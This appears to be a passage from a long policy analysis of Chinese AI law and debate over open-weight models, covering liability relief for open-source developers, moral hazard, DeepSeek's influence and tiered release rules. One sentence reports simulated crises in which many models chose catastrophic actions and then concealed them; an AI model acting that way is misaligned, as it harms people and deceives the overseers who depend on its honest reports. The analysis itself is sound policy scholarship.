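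In February 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled against a platform whose users could generate pictures of Ultraman, a fictional character to which another company held exclusive rights. According to Just Security's *Open Questions for China's Open-Source AI Regulation*, the court reasoned that the platform owed a duty of care, which it had neglected, because it served end users directly, had modified an open-source model for specific purposes and earned money from the results. The ruling offers little guidance on what the laboratory that trained the original model would owe, because the defendant was the platform.

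#### If the laboratory also sells hosted access

If the firm had instead used the laboratory's paid service and never downloaded the weights, the laboratory would probably owe its 300,000 yuan under either draft. Neither the relief in the Model AI Law nor Article 95 of the Scholars' Draft would apply, because the laboratory would be selling a service. Holding the laboratory liable seems right, because a host keeps control of its model.

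Article 90's exemption, however, covers open-source foundation models regardless of whether the provider charges for them or how customers reach them. If the bookkeeping firm were using the paid service to cheat its customers, and the laboratory knew, the laboratory could claim that it was not jointly liable because its weights were also available to download. But Article 87 makes an AI service provider jointly liable with a user if it knows about the user's wrongdoing and fails to stop it. Legislators would have to decide which article prevails.

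In a third case, the firm downloads the free weights while the laboratory sells hosted access to other customers. Under a literal reading of both drafts, that copy still counts as free. The firm might object that the free weights advertise the paid service, so the laboratory profits from them. This situation is common because DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai all publish weights and run their own services.

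### A drafter who sees no need for a special defence

Zheng Zhifeng of Southwest University of Political Science and Law helped to write the Scholars' Draft but opposes special treatment for open source in product liability law. In *人工智能产品责任的立法更新* ("Updating the Legislation on Liability for AI Products"), Zheng (2024) concludes that producers of defective AI products do not need a separate defense for open source.

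Existing defences may explain why. Under product liability law, a producer generally has to pay for damage from a defective product even if it was not careless, but one defence is to show that the defect did not exist when the product left its hands. This already protects an open-source developer in the case where it most deserves protection. The laboratory owes nothing if it can show that the bookkeeping firm's extra training caused the misreading, but it cannot use this defence if the fault was in the weights from the start. The defence depends on who caused the defect, whatever the model's price or licence.

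Another defence applies when science at the time could not have revealed the defect. Zheng would restrict it for riskier AI, for example by requiring producers to monitor their products after release. An open-source developer could follow public reports of faults but would learn nothing about private copies, so a court would have to expect less monitoring from it than from a host. Zheng would also let courts presume in some cases that the product caused the harm, which would help customers who cannot see inside a model.

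Zheng's view is compatible with the draft he co-wrote with Zhang and others. Article 88 of the draft keeps product liability law in force alongside the AI law, so a developer could be exempt from regulatory liability and still face a claim from an injured customer. On this reading, the exemption is narrower than Article 95 suggests. Its scope also depends on whether downloaded weights count as a product. Zheng thinks a product need not be physical, but that courts will have to distinguish AI products from AI services by type.

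### Whether relief removes the reason to test

People take less care when someone else bears the harm from their mistakes, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose an accident would do 100 million yuan of harm, and a laboratory could lower its probability from 5 per cent to 2 per cent by spending 2 million yuan on proper testing. Testing would reduce the expected harm by 3 million yuan, so it is worth doing. A laboratory that had to pay for all the harm would test, but one with complete immunity would save nothing by testing and would skip it unless it had another motive, such as its reputation.

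Under the second rule of the Model AI Law, by contrast, a laboratory gets relief only if it takes care. If the required compliance system included the test and a court waived all liability for laboratories that complied, a laboratory that skipped the test would pay 5 million yuan on average, while one that ran it would pay only the 2 million yuan for the test. A laboratory would therefore have more reason to test than under ordinary liability.

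Conditional relief can lead a laboratory to run a test that it would skip under ordinary liability. Victims often cannot prove where a fault came from, so suppose they recover only half of their losses. Under ordinary liability, the test would then save the laboratory 1.5 million yuan, which is less than it costs, so the laboratory would skip it. Under conditional relief, the test would save 2.5 million yuan, which is more than it costs, so the laboratory would run it. This comes at the expense of the victims of accidents that still happen, who could no longer recover anything from the laboratory.

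The moral-hazard objection is much stronger against the Scholars' Draft than against the later versions of the Model AI Law. But how well the later versions answer it depends on the national standards that developers must meet to get liability relief, and the drafters leave the content of those standards to others. If the standards require the kind of test that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, the relief rewards what the safety scientists want. If they require only written procedures and a filter for forbidden text, a laboratory could qualify without learning anything about the dangers of its weights.

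The rule for code modules has a similar weakness. Suppliers must disclose risks, but it is unclear whether this covers only the risks they know of or also those they should have known of. On the first reading, a supplier who never looks for faults has nothing to disclose and gets full protection. It would be safer to require suppliers to disclose which tests they ran as well as the results.

The Scholars' Draft also gives up a source of outside pressure on developers to be safe, because a developer that expects no claims has little reason to buy insurance. The draft encourages developers to insure themselves against claims, and Article 44 allows an insurer to inspect a policyholder's safety and raise the premium if it finds neglect. An insurer might be a stricter examiner than an official because its own money is at risk.

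### Catastrophic harm and the most capable models

None of the relief provisions makes an exception for deaths or very large-scale harm. Relief under the Model AI Law is discretionary, so a court could refuse to reduce a developer's liability after a catastrophe, but it would not have to. The exclusion in the Scholars' Draft gives courts no such discretion.

The drafters mostly have in mind a chain of businesses in which a firm adapts an open model and can pay for any harm. In the misuse that worries the safety scientists, there may be no such firm. If a criminal group uses the weights to shut down a hospital, the group is liable under any law, but the hospital will probably never find it. The only known party with any money is the laboratory that published the weights, so relieving the laboratory of liability would leave the hospital with no one to sue. This doesn't settle whether the laboratory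 ought to pay, and even without a special rule, a court might well decide that the criminals' choice broke the link between the release and the harm.

Relief from liability may make little difference in the worst cases, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a company has 1 billion yuan and its model does 100 billion yuan of damage, it will bear at most 1 per cent of the harm, so even full liability would be a weak deterrent. Awarding damages afterwards also cannot bring back the copies of the model. Rules that apply before a release therefore matter more in these cases than compensation, and the two drafts differ sharply on them. Under the Model AI Law, a dangerous free model would apparently still need a permit if the authority had put it on the negative list. The Scholars' Draft would exempt the same model from both the risk assessment and the fine.

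Neither group excludes the most capable models from its relief for open source, although European law does. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 104* shows that the EU's AI Act excuses open models from some transparency duties unless they present a "systemic risk". The Model AI Law's drafters told the University of Cologne that they had drawn to some extent on the EU's treatment of open source, but their article on open-source relief has no such exception. Kazeeva, who works at a software research centre in Austria, thinks the EU's exemptions are very limited and discourage open-source projects.

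Her worry is reasonable for small developers, but excluding the strongest models from liability relief would hardly affect them. The exclusion would apply to a handful of companies that can afford lawyers and testers, and the fear of lawsuits is least convincing as a reason to give those companies relief. Chinese legislators could copy this part of the European approach and still fully protect hobbyists and university laboratories.

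Some Chinese scholars explicitly want exemptions for open-source AI to include frontier models. Zhu Yue, one of the thirty named creators of Zhou, Cao and colleagues' *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, published an article with colleagues in *Science* in October 2025 on how Chinese regulation supports open AI. According to Kazeeva's summary, they identify six pillars, the first of which is a "presumptive" exemption for open-source AI, including frontier models. The others are an exemption for scientific research, quick court decisions on AI disputes, a flexible approach to research that uses AI, ethics reviews, and staged testing of certain models, first in a closed environment and then in real conditions.

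Under a presumptive exemption, regulators would exempt developers by default but could presumably withdraw the exemption for good reason. That is more cautious than Article 95, as long as someone has the power to withdraw the exemption before a release. Staged testing could give regulators time to do so, since a laboratory can test a model in a closed environment while it still holds the only copy. Releasing the weights, however, skips to the last stage. Kazeeva also mentions that contributors to the article came from DeepSeek and Alibaba's research institute, whose companies would benefit from the exemption. The article is therefore better evidence of what leading companies want from the law than of whether the exemption is safe.

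The drafts also reflect the models available when they were written. In the 2024 symposium, Zhao Jingwu and Zhou Ruijue of Beihang University wrote that the technical risks of generative AI were becoming stable enough to sort into types, and that systems such as Sora and Claude had done nothing far beyond what legislators had imagined. They thought that scholars had concentrated on preventing risk and neglected innovation. This view was defensible in May 2024 but is harder to hold after the hacking results that Z.ai reported for GLM-5.3.

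Not all of the drafters put innovation first. Yang Jianjun of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, who also worked on the Scholars' Draft, wrote in the same symposium that safety is the precondition for AI's long-term development and should run through the whole law. He wanted higher legal requirements for developers of critical AI. But Article 95 of the Scholars' Draft would exempt critical AI from those requirements if it is free and open, and he does not discuss the conflict.

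### Where the law stands

China still has no general AI law. In 2023 the State Council announced that it would prepare a draft for the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the body that passes most national laws. The Standing Committee's own plan, published that September, provided only for making laws or decisions on AI "as needed". In 2026 Kazeeva still discussed adoption of the Model AI Law's provisions as a hypothetical. She also writes that the Model AI Law shows what "China" intends, which overstates the standing of a text written by scholars.

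Those drafters have some access to the government. They told the University of Cologne in an interview that they were in constant contact with regulators while they wrote, and their work was part of a state-funded project. The university's introduction to the interview says that expert drafts are typically a first step towards legislation, but that legislators have relied on them to varying degrees.

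For now, courts decide such cases under the Civil Code, product liability law and the existing rules on AI services, which the Hangzhou court applied in the Ultraman case. A laboratory that publishes its weights can point to a risk notice or a compliance system as evidence that it was careful, but no statute guarantees it reduced liability in return.

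## Whether DeepSeek's success narrowed the debate

When the two groups of legal scholars wrote their rules for open-source developers in the spring of 2024, few people outside the industry had heard of DeepSeek. Less than a year later, its R1 model had made open weights a matter of national pride. This may have narrowed the debate, because anyone in China who warned about published weights would now seem to be criticising the country's most admired AI company and siding with its American rivals.

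DeepSeek's success narrowed the debate only if a fair number of people warned about the risks of releasing frontier model weights before January 2025, and fewer did so afterwards because of DeepSeek. The record of 2023 and 2024 contains a loud argument about open models and a serious one about catastrophic risk, but few people took part in both.

### Robin Li and his critics

The most prominent argument was between company bosses. Robin Li, the founder and chief executive of the search company Baidu, was the best-known defender of closed models, but he first objected to the number of models being built. According to the technology news site TMTPost, he said in November 2023 that China had more than 200 large models and that many had hardly any users. In December he called this a huge waste of resources and urged developers to build applications instead.

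By April 2024 Li was criticising open models in particular. *Open-Source AI Models Are Relatively Insignificant, Baidu's Li Says* (Liu, 2024) reports an internal speech in which he said that most of them were small and unproven at scale. He also rejected the comparison with Linux and Android, because users cannot see changes in a model's parameters. This point could also support a safety argument, since people who cannot read the weights may miss a dangerous fault in them, but Li apparently meant only that outsiders could contribute little to an open model.

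The same month, Zhou Hongyi of the security company 360 told a forum at Harvard that it was "nonsense" to call open models inferior. Caixin's *China Debates Pros and Cons of Open-Source AI Models* (2024) reports that many people took this as a reply to Li. Li also called open models an "IQ tax", meaning something that only fools pay for. In ChinaTalk's translation, his reasons concerned a model's cost and the value it delivers. TMTPost's *Cheetah Mobile CEO Calls Paid Closed Large Model as "Stupid Tax"* reports that in July Fu Sheng, who runs the software company Cheetah Mobile, said customers who pay for closed models are the ones being fooled, because a model is worth something only once a business can put it to practical use.

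In September 2024, four months before DeepSeek released R1, Li argued that China was unlikely to close its gap with the United States, partly because open models were too inefficient (Sun, 2024, *Gap Between AI Development in China and that in the U.S*).

As far as these reports show, the dispute between Li and his critics was about business. They argued over which kind of model was cheaper and stronger and whether anyone would use it, and did not discuss criminals downloading weights or developers being unable to recall them. Zhou's worry that a few companies might control AI for profit came closest to a safety argument, and he used it to defend openness. Li also had a product to protect, since Baidu said in February 2024 that its Ernie model was already adding to revenue. He had never argued for caution, but he was China's most prominent advocate of closed models until he changed his mind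 in 2025.

### The scientists' separate argument

Chinese scientists were meanwhile discussing catastrophic risks from AI. *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) traces the discussion back to about 2020. Gao Wen, a dean at Peking University who has lectured the Politburo on AI, co-wrote a 2021 paper about machines that improve themselves until they far surpass humans. He and his co-authors thought the result would be catastrophic unless people took sufficient countermeasures. In October 2023, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan joined Western scientists in asking large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

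At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Gao described human-level general AI as a distant possibility, but Yao and Zhou Bowen called for an urgent shift of research towards safety. Fu Sheng made his remark about closed models at the same conference. *Use of Large Language Models Is More Important Than Tech* (Liu, 2024) reports that Robin Li also said there that open and closed models were both useless without applications. Apparently no one connected the argument about safety with the one about open and closed models.

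Sheehan does not discuss open weights in his account of these years. This may only reflect his interests, but it is consistent with the other evidence. He also observes that Chinese academics have more influence on policy than company executives do, so the executives who argued over openness were not the people officials consulted about danger.

A few people did connect open-sourcing with safety in 2024. In April, Concordia AI published its report on responsible open-sourcing, and the Model AI Law's drafters made relief from liability depend on safety measures. The experts whom Xu and Castro interviewed that spring worried that criminals would misuse open models. Any narrowing of the debate has to be measured from this small group, which excludes Robin Li because his case for closed models was not about safety.

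### Celebration, and Baidu's change of course

Chinese media and business leaders celebrated R1. ChinaTalk collected examples in the week after the release. Feng Ji, whose studio made the hit video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, called DeepSeek an achievement that shapes "our national destiny". Zhou Hongyi wanted the company in a Chinese "Avengers Team" to challenge American dominance. An opinion article in China Daily declared that "AI is not American Intelligence" and that open development was the better way. *AI大模型之战* (2025) ("The Battle of the Large AI Models"), in the Shanghai magazine Xinmin Weekly, credited DeepSeek's lean engineering and open sharing with breaking through America's technology barriers. A commentary by the editors of the *Beijing Cultural Review*, translated in ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*, contrasted DeepSeek's "human-centered" path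 with that of runaway American capital.

Some of the praise for DeepSeek was wrong in a way that matters for safety. Global Times' *The wisdom of openness* (2025) said that DeepSeek had made its training data transparent. DeepSeek had not done so, and readers who believed the claim would greatly overestimate how much of the model outsiders can check.

The official *Science and Technology Daily* ran similar pieces through the summer. In February, *Open Source Propels Global AI Innovation* (Yu, 2025) presented DeepSeek as evidence of China's leading role in making AI available to everyone. Yu's August article, *Open-source AI Path to Inclusiveness* (2025), describes how a team built a translation system on DeepSeek in seven hours to help rescuers after the earthquake in Myanmar. Yu mentions "challenges that lie ahead" but does not say what they are.

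Journalists reported faults, though mostly ones that annoy users. Xinmin Weekly acknowledged that DeepSeek had made things up, but called it the best free AI available.

People in the industry talked mainly about price. On 26 January the investment firm Shixiang gathered dozens of researchers, investors and engineers behind closed doors, and later published notes that ChinaTalk translated. The participants thought that if an open model could do 95 per cent of what an expensive closed one does, customers would use the open one. They brought up safety in this part of the discussion only to compare DeepSeek with Anthropic, which had spent a lot of time on it. They said DeepSeek would have to consider doing the same if it wanted European and American markets to accept it in the long run.

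This was a bad time to sell a closed Chinese model. DeepSeek charged between a twenty-fifth and a fiftieth of OpenAI's price for a comparable model, according to Caixin's *Open Source Success Drives Openness in the Global AI Race* (2025). Baidu had an early lead, claiming 100 million chatbot users by the end of 2023, but Fortune (2025) reported that it now had many Chinese rivals. Its main business was also declining. Dolphin Research's *Baidu (Minutes)* (2025), a record of the company's 18 February call with investors, describes falling advertising sales and fewer monthly users of its mobile app. In June, Baidu published the weights of Ernie 4.5.

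These troubles are enough to explain the decision. Li had argued that open models were inefficient, and a rival had just released an efficient one. Political pressure may also have contributed, since a chief executive who kept belittling open models that spring would have looked unpatriotic as well as mistaken. But Baidu's conduct can be explained without it, and other bosses made the same change. OODA Loop's *China’s love of open-source AI may shut down fast* lists Li with the heads of Alibaba and Tencent as converts to open source, and expresses doubt that they will keep giving their models away.

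### Zheng Yongnian's "open-source country"

The most ambitious proposal of those months came from Zheng Yongnian, a political scientist at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, who asked early in 2025 whether China could become an "open-source country". His colleague Jiang Yuhao takes up the question in IPP (2025), the quarterly of a public policy institute in Guangzhou whose academic committee Zheng chairs. Jiang takes the phrase to mean a country of open innovation, one that engages more with the rest of the world and gives more of its own people and industries the means to innovate. Publishing model weights is only a small part of that, so someone could support the whole programme and still think that a company should not release a particular model's weights.

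Jiang and three other scholars, among them Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, then argue for lighter regulation. They write that China tends to regulate industries before they mature. Ministries and local governments issued nearly 30 measures on AI in the last four months of 2023 alone, when the problems they addressed were still mostly imaginary. The scholars accept that the state should regulate AI's risks, but they want development to come first. They finished most of the article in mid-December 2024, weeks before R1 was released, so DeepSeek did not create this line of thought, though its success must have drawn many more readers to it.

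These advocates of openness also disliked nationalism. Jiang and his co-authors complain that American restrictions have provoked a backlash in China, in which people twist "self-reliance" to mean doing research in isolation. They compare this with the Soviet Union, whose isolated scientists made great discoveries that went unused. Zheng Yongnian made a similar complaint in a September 2025 *South China Morning Post* interview, republished as Sinification's *Sinicising AI*. He said that Chinese scholars who demonise the West because the West demonises China are only trading insults, and called the result "fake scholarship".

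The man who wanted to make openness a national programme also criticised the mood that supposedly silenced its opponents. Yet he and his colleagues pay little attention to the safety scientists' concern, and neither he nor the four scholars consider what should happen if a model is too dangerous to publish. In the interview he calls China somewhat overregulated and cites the start-up Manus, which had moved to Singapore. His worry about open-source AI is that it will make the output of Chinese and American models increasingly alike.

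### Six pages in a scientific journal

The article by Zheng Xiaolong and Li Jiatong in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' bulletin is a useful example of what scientists were writing at the height of the enthusiasm for DeepSeek. They finished revising it on 7 March 2025, and it has a section on the risks of open models. Zheng works at the academy's Institute of Automation, which had become a founding member of the China AI Safety and Development Association a month earlier.

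The section and a later passage on copyright name these risks:

- Malicious users may extract sensitive information from published data and parameters, or use the model to spread false information that harms public safety.
- The model may repeat biases in its training data about gender, culture, region or politics.
- Companies may find it hard to earn money from something they give away.
- Models invent facts and behave unpredictably, which could have serious consequences in high-risk settings.
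- Attackers can study open code and exploit its weaknesses.
- Developers may train on data without tracing who owns it, which could expose the whole industry to lawsuits.

Zheng and Li do not list among the risks that a release cannot be undone. They also do not mention that users can train away a model's refusals, or discuss weapons. In describing their first risk, they partly assume that developers publish their training data, although they point out elsewhere that the developers of many open models, such as Meta's Llama, do not. They also accept the companies' claim that a community of users finds and repairs flaws quickly.

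Zheng and Li come close to the safety scientists' argument once, when they list strict version control and safety testing among the advantages of closed models. A developer who publishes the weights gives up version control and so cannot withdraw a faulty version. But Zheng and Li list these advantages with business customers in mind, who want a stable product.

The omission may mean little, since the article is six pages long and mostly about innovation, and the authors may not have thought of the point. They also resist the general mood. They give the weaknesses of open and closed models similar space, decline to say which is better, and ask for "cold" thinking about a "hot" industry. A companion article in the same issue, Wu's *Thoughts on AI innovation and open source development* (2025), is more admiring and recommends DeepSeek's practice as an example to learn from.

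The omission would be evidence that the debate narrowed only if it were new. If the same authors, or others in the same journal, had written in 2023 or 2024 that a release cannot be undone, their silence on the point in March 2025 would be striking. No such article is known, so the omission is equally consistent with DeepSeek having narrowed the debate and with most scientists never having considered the point.

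### Evidence that the debate went on

Discussion of AI safety in general continued after DeepSeek's success. Ding Xuexiang, one of China's seven most senior leaders, spoke at Davos the day after R1's release. He called unchecked competition in AI a "gray rhino", meaning a likely danger that people neglect, and compared safety to the brakes a driver needs before accelerating. Concordia AI records more examples from the following weeks. In late February the government added AI to the risks that its national emergency plan tells officials to monitor, and Xi Jinping treated AI safety as part of public security at a Politburo study session. A government research institute asked 17 companies, including DeepSeek, to report by 15 March on how they were carrying out the voluntary safety commitments they had signed in December. Researchers from institutions led by Andrew Yao helped to run 14,400 simulated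 crises with 12 leading models, and found that many of the models chose catastrophic actions and then tried to conceal them.

The founding of the China AI Safety and Development Association in February is another example. Chinese state media covered its Paris launch extensively, and the timing suggests that DeepSeek's success had not made safety an embarrassing subject. But the founders could discuss catastrophic risks in Paris without mentioning DeepSeek's weights, so the launch is good evidence about the wider safety debate but weak evidence about the debate over releasing weights.

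The annual meeting of China's legislature in March is often a guide to political priorities. The government's main report to the meeting did not address AI safety. Concordia AI found much the same mixture of signals as the year before, so the omission may not have been an effect of the excitement over DeepSeek.

The best evidence on weights themselves comes from a national safety framework that a standards body under the internet regulator issued in September 2024, before R1, and revised a year later. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the revised version as China's first authoritative discussion of the risks of open-weight models. The revision warns that flaws in a base model can spread to the products built on it, and that open models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". It contains more about the dangers of openness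 than the original, whereas a narrowing of the debate would lead one to expect less. Sheehan and Singer attribute the change to the rapid spread of Chinese open models, so DeepSeek's success seems to have put the risk on the official agenda. They find the proposed remedy unsatisfying, however, since it amounts to a call for stronger assessment.

Legal opinion became more varied, if anything, after DeepSeek's success. In June 2025 the drafters of the Model AI Law kept the conditions they had attached to liability relief in 2024, although dropping them would have been popular at the time. Four months later, the article in *Science* to which DeepSeek and Alibaba staff contributed proposed a presumptive exemption that would include frontier models. Ordinary users had doubts too. In July 2025, ModelScope's users mentioned unknown safety risks more often than any other obstacle.

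By 2026, Z.ai was delaying a release for security checks and signing a framework with Concordia AI that calls releasing weights irreversible. If DeepSeek's success discouraged such statements, the effect had worn off within two years.

### Why few people raised the point in early 2025

Still, much of what Chinese writers published about open models in the first half of 2025 was praise, and warnings about irreversible release are hard to find. At least four explanations are possible, and they lead to different predictions.

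| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Commercial interest | People with ties to companies that publish weights say less about the risks than independent scholars |
| The models did not yet seem dangerous | Warnings increase as Chinese models gain dangerous skills |
| Resentment of American criticism | Warnings become rarer when Americans attack Chinese models |
| Self-censorship | The same people are more worried in private than in print |

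Commercial interest explains the companies' positions well, Baidu's most of all, and helps to explain the *Science* article. It explains much less about Zheng and Li, who work for a state academy. Z.ai's later caution is also hard to explain this way, because the company had as much to lose as any other.

The second explanation fits the timing best. Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory found no model over their red lines in mid-2025, and participants in the Shixiang meeting saw R1 as a cheap way to catch up with others' work. Z.ai became cautious in August 2026, when its own tests showed how much better GLM-5.3 was at hacking than its predecessor. This pattern is what one would expect if people speak up when they see a danger. However, the argument that release is irreversible concerns future models, so anyone who accepted it could have made it in 2025, as Concordia AI had in 2024. The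 harmlessness of the models therefore explains why most people were not interested, but not why anyone already worried would have kept quiet.

Press coverage shows resentment of the United States, but its effect on views about open weights is less clear. A proud reader might defend DeepSeek's openness against American critics, but the backlash that Jiang and his co-authors describe pushed people towards closed research. Someone who resents American chip controls could well ask why Chinese companies should give their best work to American firms for free. Later events also count against this explanation. American complaints about Chinese open models were loud in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's president criticised the release of GLM-5.3, yet Z.ai signed its framework with Concordia AI that November.

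Self-censorship is the hardest to judge because it leaves little evidence. In the September 2025 interview, Zheng Yongnian says that one kind of Chinese think tank just approves whatever the government asks it to look at. He also says that scholars cannot control the tendency to see everything through ideology and "can only feel helpless about it". He is well placed to know, but he was talking about the social sciences and policy advice, and he did not claim that anyone was afraid to discuss model weights.

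His colleagues' article suggests that scholars could still make daring proposals. They propose loosening the "firewall" that blocks foreign websites, so that open-source communities can assemble better training data. That is surely a more sensitive subject in China than fine-tuning. But they were criticising the state for too much control and arguing for openness, which officials had begun to praise. Asking for more openness may have been safer than asking for less, especially after Xi endorsed open-source AI in 2026.

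The closed-door Shixiang meeting is a rough test of self-censorship, since people usually speak more freely in private. The participants still talked about price and performance. This is only weak evidence against self-censorship, because the hosts published the notes and investors would have been interested in price anyway.

No Chinese safety scientist is known to have said that DeepSeek's success made it harder to discuss the risks of releasing model weights. Such a statement would be valuable, but its absence is only weak evidence that the debate did not narrow, because researchers who avoid a subject in public are unlikely to say so publicly.

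Better evidence would be fairly easy to collect. Someone could ask the same Chinese experts Xu and Castro's 2024 questions again, with a promise of anonymity. If they are as worried as before but have stopped writing about it, self-censorship becomes much more likely. If they are less worried, the interviewer can ask what changed their minds. Comparing what the same researchers publish in Chinese and in English would also help. A warning that appears only in English would suggest pressure from readers or editors at home, though some authors may be telling foreign readers what they want to hear.

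Researchers could also count how many Chinese articles mention irreversible release or the removal of safeguards each month, and note which authors have ties to companies. A sudden drop in February 2025 would suggest that DeepSeek's success contributed to the change, while a rise in August 2026 would suggest that the models' growing skill at hacking did.

Anyone measuring whether the debate narrowed would have to count the warnings as well as their share of all articles. To take invented figures, suppose that 200 articles on open models appeared in 2024 and 10 of them warned that a release cannot be undone. After R1, many journalists and economists take up the subject for the first time, and 2025 brings 600 articles, 12 of them with that warning. The share has fallen from 5 per cent to 2, and a reader who looks at a random handful will probably see no warnings, even though their number has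 risen and nobody need have stopped giving them. Something like this may well have happened in 2025, because DeepSeek drew in many people who had never thought about model weights before.

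## Proposals to make release depend on a model's capability

Several of the Chinese warnings about open weights in 2026 included proposals for tiered rules, which would let companies keep publishing most of their models. The form of release would depend on what a model can do. Anyone could download a weak model, a stronger one would be released in stages or to selected users, and the most dangerous ones would stay on their developers' computers. Chinese legal scholars have proposed such rules, and Concordia AI and Z.ai have written one for developers to adopt voluntarily. None of these proposals is legally binding.

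### How a tiered rule works

Anyone drafting a tiered rule first has to choose what to measure. Computing power is the easiest choice, because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each fragment of text the model reads. A model with 27 billion weights that reads 30 trillion fragments therefore needs 6 × 27 billion × 30 trillion operations, or about 4.9 × 10²⁴. If the threshold were 10²⁵ operations, this model would fall in the lower tier. A model with 95 billion weights trained on the same text would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations and fall in the upper tier.

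The computing power used to train a model is only a rough measure of its capability, because a small model can gain skills with little computing power by training on a stronger model's answers. Size is also a rough measure, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, still find it useful for telling very different models apart, since some of the ten most downloaded open language models in mid-2025 were about 400 times as large as others.

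Test results measure ability more directly. A tester might give the model 100 known software flaws and count how many it turns into working attacks. The count depends on how hard the tester tries, because a model given better tools or more time will usually exploit more of the flaws.

A rule can also depend on how a model is used, and treat a model that reads hospital scans more strictly than one that writes poems. This works for a finished product, but a developer that publishes weights doesn't know what people will do with them. In practice, a rule based on use can bind only the firms that build on the model.

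The next step is to set thresholds. Suppose a model becomes dangerous once it can complete 60 per cent of the tasks in a hacking test, and users can raise its score by up to 15 percentage points by training a downloaded copy further. The threshold for full release would then have to be 45 per cent. It could be higher for a hosted model, because the developer can limit how customers modify it.

Under these proposals, the developer tests the model before release, and the result determines how it is released. The developer could offer the weights for free download, delay their release, publish a weaker version, give the weights only to approved users, or keep the model on its own service. Giving the weights to approved users is risky because one leak can make them available to everyone. If each user independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak is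 about 10 per cent with 10 users and 87 per cent with 200.

### What the Chinese lawyers propose

Cheung and Wang (2026) write that Beijing is "converging" on a three-level system. Companies would release basic capabilities freely, submit frontier capabilities to a security review, and confine the most sensitive models to domestic use. Their analysis, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, was written for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group. In their conclusion, they more cautiously describe the system as still under discussion among legal scholars and in the Party's mouthpiece.

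The proposal closest to their summary comes from Chen Bing of Nankai University. In May 2026 he spoke at a roundtable that the Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court had convened, and suggested three tiers:

1. Developers of basic, general-purpose open-source technology would file it with a regulator.
2. Strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment.
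3. Core technology that bears on national security would in principle stay closed, or open only in a limited way within a strictly controlled scope.

Chen's third tier differs slightly from "domestic use". A company could comply by offering a hosted service inside China, but it could hardly publish weights for Chinese users alone, because a single copy sent abroad would defeat the restriction.

Chen's tiers also seem to grade technology more by its strategic value than by the harm it could do. A model that designs excellent computer chips is worth a lot to a rival country but offers little to a criminal, so export controls suit it. A safety scientist would worry far more about a small model that helps make a virus more infectious, which may be very dangerous despite having almost no strategic value. Chen's scheme might let that model through as basic technology unless somebody decided that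 it affected national security.

According to Cheung and Wang, Huang Li argues in a 2026 article in the Chinese journal *Science and Technology Management Research* that the government should keep a negative list of models that developers may not publish. The list would cover any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make part of a chemical or biological weapon, or whose parameters, once public, would help people find vulnerabilities in computer systems. A major project of the National Social Science Fund supported her research, but that doesn't make her proposal government policy.

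Her criterion for weapons is fairly clear, but it needs a threshold, because a model that only repeats a textbook also helps a little. Her criterion for vulnerabilities is harder to apply. If it covers every model that can find flaws in software, it would bar the release of most good coding models, including the GLM-5.2 that Hugging Face used to investigate the attack on its systems. If it means that attackers could study the parameters for weaknesses in products built on them, it might bar every open model, because anyone can study published weights.

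Cheung and Wang also count Zhang Huibin, Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan among the experts who favour tiered regulation. This is loosely true, but a law can regulate AI in tiers without applying those tiers to the release of weights. In the Scholars' Draft, Zhang Linghan's group put stricter duties on "critical AI" but exempted free open models from the whole law. In the abstract of *From Open-Source Code to Open Weights*, Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei call for turning open weights into widely shared infrastructure and do not mention tiers.

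There are also some signs of official interest. China's highest court invited Chen to speak, though this does not mean that its judges share Chen's views. A stronger sign came in late July, when Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, explained the reasoning behind tiers to a general audience. Officials have also reportedly talked with companies about limits on the most advanced models.

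The analysts are inferring from these pieces that Beijing is converging on tiers. They may well be right, but similar forecasts have a poor record. Webster points out that observers have speculated since January 2025 that the government would eventually force Chinese AI to become more closed, yet the open releases have continued. On 13 August 2026, the day Cheung and Wang's analysis appeared, DeepSeek launched the official version of its open V4 Pro and Alibaba published the weights of its largest Qwen 3.8 model, according to Lv (2026) in *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals*.

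### The permit list in the Model AI Law

The Model AI Law has contained a two-tier rule since its first version in 2023, which DigiChina published in English. Products on a negative list would need a permit, and the rest would need only a filing. A national AI authority would draw up the list, considering how much a product matters to the economy and society and what harm could follow if someone attacked, altered, destroyed or illegally obtained it. These criteria fit a power company's control system better than an open model, which anyone can legally download.

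For the lower tier, a provider would file its details and a safety self-assessment within ten working days after offering the product. That is late for an open model, which people can copy thousands of times within days. A separate article requires security testing before launch, but the authority would not see the self-assessment until it was too late to prevent the release.

Under the much stricter upper tier, a company would need a permit before developing or offering a listed product. It would have to be established in China and led by a Chinese citizen, employ safety specialists and submit a security assessment. The authority would have ten working days for a first check and up to 55 days for a decision, about ten weeks in all. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed models when its weights came out, so a ten-week wait before release would have more than doubled its lag.

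A permit for a hosted service would probably not cover a later release of the weights. Article 29 requires a new application if a change in who uses a product or how they use it alters its risks, and free download changes both. Article 50 is a bigger obstacle because it requires providers of listed products to ensure that people can intervene and take over at any time, which a developer cannot ensure for copies on other people's machines. Unless the authority shifted this duty to each downstream deployer, the upper tier would in effect allow only managed access.

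The rule also requires a company to apply for a permit before development, when it can estimate how much computing power it will use but not what the model will be able to do. If the model unexpectedly turned out to be good at hacking, the authority would have to add it to the list afterwards, which would help only if the company still had the only copy.

Zhou and colleagues kept the permit list in the third version. *AI Safety in China #20*, a Concordia AI newsletter, describes it as a licensing system for high-risk applications. If so, it might not cover a general-purpose model that has no particular application until someone downloads it. The drafters leave the list's contents to the future authority, so it is unclear from the text whether GLM-5.3 or any other existing model would need a permit.

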